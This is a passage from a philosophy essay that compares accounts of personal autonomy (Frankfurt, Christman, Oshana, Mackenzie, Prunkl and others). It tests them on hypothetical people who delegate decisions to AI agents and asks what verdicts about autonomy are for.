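| Drifter | Loss: she has never considered whether she wants to delegate | No loss: she would not object if she looked back | Depends on whether she would answer for it if asked | No loss: she is not following a norm | No loss: she can stop at any time | No loss: she follows nobody else's will |
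| Steered user | No loss: she stands behind her liking for delegation | Depends on whether she would disown the liking (she would in version A) | No loss: she sees herself as the reviewer does | No loss: she is not following a norm | Depends on whether the steering hinders her reflection | Depends on whether she would object to the steering (she would in version A) |
| Self-doubter | No loss: she has no wish to change | Depends on whether she would reject her self-distrust if she saw where it came from | Mackenzie: loss, because she lacks self-respect. Westlund: depends on whether she would answer for herself | Depends on whether she can see that her belief about herself is false | Loss: she does not think herself worthy of directing her life | Depends on how easily someone could take control of her |
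| Norm-follower | No loss: she accepts the norm wholeheartedly | No loss: she would still accept the norm after reflection | No loss: she respects herself and can discuss the norm with critics | Depends on whether she can recognise reasons that the norm leaves out | Depends on what her neighbours would do if she stopped | No loss: she follows a norm, not a person's wishes |
| Locked-in user | No loss: her liking is wholehearted | No loss: she has the reviewer's history | No loss: she sees herself as the reviewer does | No loss: she liked delegating before she lost the alternative | Loss: she cannot leave, and her provider can change the agent's goals | Loss: the bank's rule would stop her from leaving |

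The reviewer gets the same verdict on every account, but any two accounts differ on at least one of the other people. Frankfurt's account is the only one on which the drifter definitely falls short of autonomy, even though it is usually thought permissive.

### One difference at a time

The reviewer and the locked-in user differ only in the power that other people have over them. Oshana, Garnett and Mackenzie (in her 2014 proposal) think this power affects a person's autonomy, but Frankfurt, Christman and Westlund do not. All six could agree on every fact about the two women and still disagree about the verdict. Studying people who use AI can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what autonomy is.

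More knowledge would help us judge the cases of the reviewer and the steered user. Frankfurt would still deny that it matters how the steered user came to like delegating. But Christman and Garnett both want to know how she would react to the truth, and someone could find that out by telling her. They usually agree about her, but they disagree if she would be furious with the company and still glad that she likes delegating. On Christman's later account, the liking is then her own, while on Garnett's, the company has subjected her to its will. Both could be right, since Christman's verdict is about her desire and Garnett's is about her relation to the company.

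The self-doubter could stop delegating as easily as the reviewer could, and as far as we know nobody has manipulated her. Mackenzie and Oshana still agree that she lacks some autonomy, because both think an autonomous person must regard herself as fit to run her life.

These verdicts suggest different remedies. The locked-in user needs her bank to start answering the telephone, the steered user needs to know what her provider did, and the self-doubter probably needs people who ask what she wants and wait for her answer.

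### What has the reviewer lost?

The reviewer is the hardest case for the view that all delegation reduces autonomy. She has kept her skills, her self-respect and her power to stop delegating, so if she has lost autonomy, she would have to have lost something other than these.

Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, argues that people do not give up autonomy just by delegating. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to buy whatever he wants. Nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he buys, and it would be odd to say she has given up her autonomy. Prunkl thinks the same is true of handing tasks to an AI system, provided the person does so voluntarily and with informed consent.

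This is a good reason to think that the reviewer was autonomous in choosing to delegate, but a weaker reason to think that she remains autonomous afterwards. Sarah has only asked John to buy groceries, which will last her about a week. If she asked him to choose her job, her doctors and her friends for the next twenty years, she might do so just as voluntarily, but she could hardly know what she was agreeing to. The reviewer partly makes up for this by reading summaries and sometimes changing her mind.

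On Joseph Raz's view, the reviewer may have lost some autonomy, because he thinks autonomous people shape their lives through successive decisions, and the reviewer now makes fewer of them. Garnett's idea of a self-authored life could also imply a loss, if we extend it from people who defer to someone's wishes to people who follow someone's judgement. Friedman might find a slight loss, since she thinks some choices affirm autonomy more than others.

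According to Mackenzie, Martha Nussbaum thinks a person can have the capability of practical reason and choose not to use it, but people have autonomy only when they exercise that autonomy. The reviewer still has the capability but uses it less than she did, so if Nussbaum is right, the reviewer may have less autonomy. Mackenzie doubts that anyone could develop the capability without exercising it. If people also need to exercise it to keep it, the reviewer could lose some of the capability too.

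Even so, it would not follow that all delegation reduces autonomy. If the reviewer uses the hours she saves to think about whether to adopt a child, she may be exercising her judgement more than she did when she spent evenings comparing electricity tariffs. A critic who cares about the exercise of autonomy has to look at which decisions the reviewer has given up and which she has made since.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

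Mackenzie thinks that philosophers often talk at cross-purposes because they assume autonomy is one thing. In *Three Dimensions of Autonomy*, her chapter in Veltman and Piper's 2014 collection, she argues that it has these dimensions, each of which comes in degrees:

- Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make important choices about one's life and carry them out.
- Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that express who one is, on the basis of values that are one's own.
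- Self-authorization is regarding oneself as having the authority to run one's life, which includes being ready to answer for it. This also depends on being recognised by others as someone with that authority.

The dimensions affect one another, but a person can have much of one and little of another. Mackenzie introduces self-determination partly to improve on Oshana's account. She agrees with Oshana that people cannot lead autonomous lives if their options are severely restricted and others control them. But she thinks Oshana goes too far in saying that such people do not govern themselves, because some plainly do. She also revises her earlier view that self-authorization is necessary for self-governance.

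The reviewer does well on all three dimensions. The drifter probably does too. She has the same freedom and skills, and Mackenzie favours a test of authenticity like Christman's, which asks how a person would respond if she reflected. Self-authorization also doesn't require that anyone has challenged her, as long as she would be prepared to answer. The self-doubter is free to stop and has the skills to manage by herself, but she has little self-authorization.

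The locked-in user has lost some self-determination. She could also lose some self-authorization if her bank, employer and clinic start to treat her AI agent, rather than her, as the one to ask.

In version A, the steered user's liking for delegation is not authentic, so she lacks some self-governance. But Mackenzie also lists freedom from manipulation among the conditions of self-determination. If the provider manipulated her, she has lost some self-determination in version B too, even though she would accept the liking as her own. Christman's test alone cannot detect this loss.

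On Mackenzie's account, as on Oshana's, the norm-follower's self-determination depends on what her neighbours would do if she stopped delegating. Mackenzie thinks self-governance requires, among other things, being able to imagine living differently. So a norm-follower who can imagine choosing her own knee treatment, and what she might like about doing so, has more self-governance than one who cannot.

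Prunkl divides autonomy into two parts, authenticity and agency, for thinking about AI. Authenticity means having beliefs and values that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency means being able to make and carry out decisions and take charge of important parts of one's life, which requires certain freedoms and meaningful options. These are close to Mackenzie's self-governance and self-determination.

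The division is useful for regulators because it separates a provider that manipulates its users from a bank that leaves its customers no alternative, and a law against one would not prevent the other. But it does not easily capture what is wrong in the self-doubter's case. She has plenty of options, and her low opinion of herself may be authentic, since she might accept it even after seeing where it came from. We need Mackenzie's third dimension to explain why her autonomy is still in doubt.

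Writers also use the same words to draw different distinctions. A speech from the University of Oxford (2026) defines agency as the ability to take effective means to one's ends. It treats autonomy separately, as something people lose when their apparent judgement is no longer their own. By this definition, the locked-in user may have more agency than before, because her AI agent is good at getting her what she wants. By Prunkl's definition, she has less, because she has lost an important option. This disagreement is only about words, since both definitions are consistent with the same facts about her life.

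### Does this settle the dispute?

Mackenzie's proposal resolves part of the disagreement. Christman would say that the locked-in user is autonomous, and Oshana would say that she is not. Both can be right if Christman is describing her self-governance and Oshana is describing her self-determination. They may also agree that the bank's rule is unjust. According to Mackenzie, Christman thinks justice requires guaranteed access to basic rights, liberties and capabilities because of their role in enabling autonomy. He could therefore condemn the rule and deny only that it makes this particular customer less autonomous.

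Other disputes concern a single dimension, so dividing autonomy into three does not resolve them. Frankfurt and Christman both try to explain when a desire is a person's own, and they give incompatible answers about the steered user in version A, so at most one of them is right about that case. Mackenzie accepts that her proposal is a map of the concept and that philosophers will go on disagreeing about what each dimension requires.

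Some philosophers would also reject this way of dividing up autonomy. Oshana thinks that one social-relational account best captures what we value about autonomy and best serves the various purposes for which we use the concept. She might say that describing the locked-in user as someone who "governs herself but lacks self-determination" is just a polite way of saying that the user does not run her own life.

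The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether any of the three dimensions is necessary or sufficient for autonomy, and whether a person could be fully autonomous with only one of them. Mackenzie does not offer a formula, and she denies that a single idea has to underlie all three, because many social concepts do not have tidy boundaries. She also thinks it would be a mistake to replace the word "autonomy" with talk of the dimensions alone, since the word is important in many social practices.

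A fully autonomous person seems to need a good deal of all three, since someone with no freedom, no values of her own or no sense that her life is hers to run has an obvious complaint. But the locked-in user has a great deal of self-governance and less self-determination, and there may be no further fact about whether she is autonomous overall.

The dimensions can also conflict. Suppose a town council wants to stop AI agents from choosing medical treatments without asking the patient. Residents would get more practice at making these decisions, which might improve their self-governance. Doctors would have to talk to them, which might help the self-doubter see herself as someone worth asking. But the reviewer would lose a freedom she values and uses. Mackenzie can explain why the proposal would both increase and reduce autonomy. She gives no general rule for deciding which effect matters more,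 though she suggests it depends on the context.

### What is the verdict for?

For democratic citizenship, Mackenzie suggests setting a high standard for self-determination, so that people have extensive liberties and opportunities, but a low standard for counting someone as self-governing. For medical decisions, she thinks self-governance and self-authorization are probably the most important dimensions. If a patient falls short, other people should usually help her decide, although sometimes a guardian or relative must decide for her. An account of autonomy that works well for one purpose may therefore work badly for another.

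One purpose of an account of autonomy is to determine whether consent is valid, such as whether other people may act on Ruth's signature when she signs a contract with her agent's provider. If the standard is too low, companies can hold people to agreements they never understood, but if it is too high, other people will make decisions for competent adults. This favours a modest account, such as Sarah Buss's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss thinks people govern themselves unless an affliction, such as intense pain, fear or depression, is severe enough to distort their reasoning.

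The norm-follower and the locked-in user can easily consent by Buss's standard. The self-doubter can too, unless her self-doubt is a symptom of something like severe depression. But the steered user in version A may be healthy, so the standard does not explain why her agreement might be invalid. We also need a condition about what her provider concealed, such as Prunkl's requirement of informed consent.

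A second purpose is to judge how well someone's life is going. The standard for this can be more demanding, because nobody loses rights by falling short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes basic autonomy, a minimal status most adults have, from ideal autonomy, an achievement people can aim for. Raz's view and the idea of a self-authored life are more helpful as accounts of the ideal. The reviewer might use them to decide whether to start choosing her own contracts again, but it would be absurd for her clinic to refuse her signature because she fell short of them.

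People also use the concept of autonomy to judge whether a social arrangement is just, which means considering everyone it affects, not only those who are content with it. Oshana's account and Mackenzie's idea of self-determination are both well suited to this. Mackenzie thinks basic justice requires securing the conditions for self-determination, and she connects this with the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what people are able to do and be. For example, Elizabeth Anderson's list of what people need to be equal citizens includes communication and taking part in the system of cooperation. If every bank and clinic in a town deals only with AI agents, residents without an agent lack some of this, even if the locked-in user never minds.

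Prunkl's argument leads in a similar direction. People already depend on electricity and on one another, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. Prunkl instead judges a dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible. We can judge the bank's rule by that standard without finding anything wrong with the locked-in user's mind.

Ruth's clinic, her sister and her government could therefore reach different verdicts about her without contradicting one another. The clinic might be right to accept her consent, her sister right to think she is missing out on something, and the government right to require her bank to offer an alternative.

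One might object that whether Ruth governs herself should not depend on what anyone wants to use the answer for. Parvin's review of *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2007) quotes a similar complaint from Oshana, who suspects that philosophers who judge accounts of autonomy by their political implications are "not concerned with autonomy but with political theory". Parvin replies that political theory helps us work out how much of an account like hers we can hope to achieve in practice.

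Oshana is right that usefulness does not make an account true. An AI provider would find it useful to have a standard of consent that all its customers met, but that is no reason to accept one. Our purpose should determine which question we ask, but not the answer. A doctor might say that a man is fit to fly but not fit to dive. The airline and the diving school need to know different things, but both answers depend on the state of his lungs, not on whether either business wants him as a customer.

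### Can a loss of autonomy be worth it?

Oshana's account is one of the most demanding in the table, but she does not think autonomy always comes first. In *How Much Should We Value Autonomy?* (2003), she warns against being "blinded" by the ideal, for example by believing that interfering with a person's autonomy is never justified. Her test for whose autonomy deserves protection is based on Mill's harm principle, so it gives no reason to take decisions away from Ruth, who is not harming anyone. But a delegator can also weigh her own autonomy against other things she cares about.

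Suppose a woman with a dangerous heart condition lets her hospital run an AI agent that sets her medication, her working hours and how far she may travel. She cannot overrule it, and the hospital can change its instructions. On Oshana's account, she has clearly lost autonomy. But she may live long enough to see her grandchildren grow up. Wall argues that even if autonomy is good for people whatever they want, it is implausible that autonomy is the only such good. Health and family life could be good for her in the same way, and together they might matter more than the autonomy she has given up.

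Someone who defends delegation can therefore accept that it reduces autonomy, since that loss alone does not make it a mistake. Oshana adds that we value autonomy and contentment for different reasons, which is easy to overlook when we only ask how much each is worth. Even if this woman is right that the years with her grandchildren were worth the exchange, she has still lost something, because those years do not give her back her say over where she travels.

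A loss can also be worth accepting and still be unnecessary. The locked-in user may be better off with an AI agent than without one, but she would probably be better off still if she had the agent and could also reach her bank by telephone. Her savings and mended knee are good reasons to have the agent, but they justify preventing her from leaving only if she could not have had them while free to leave.
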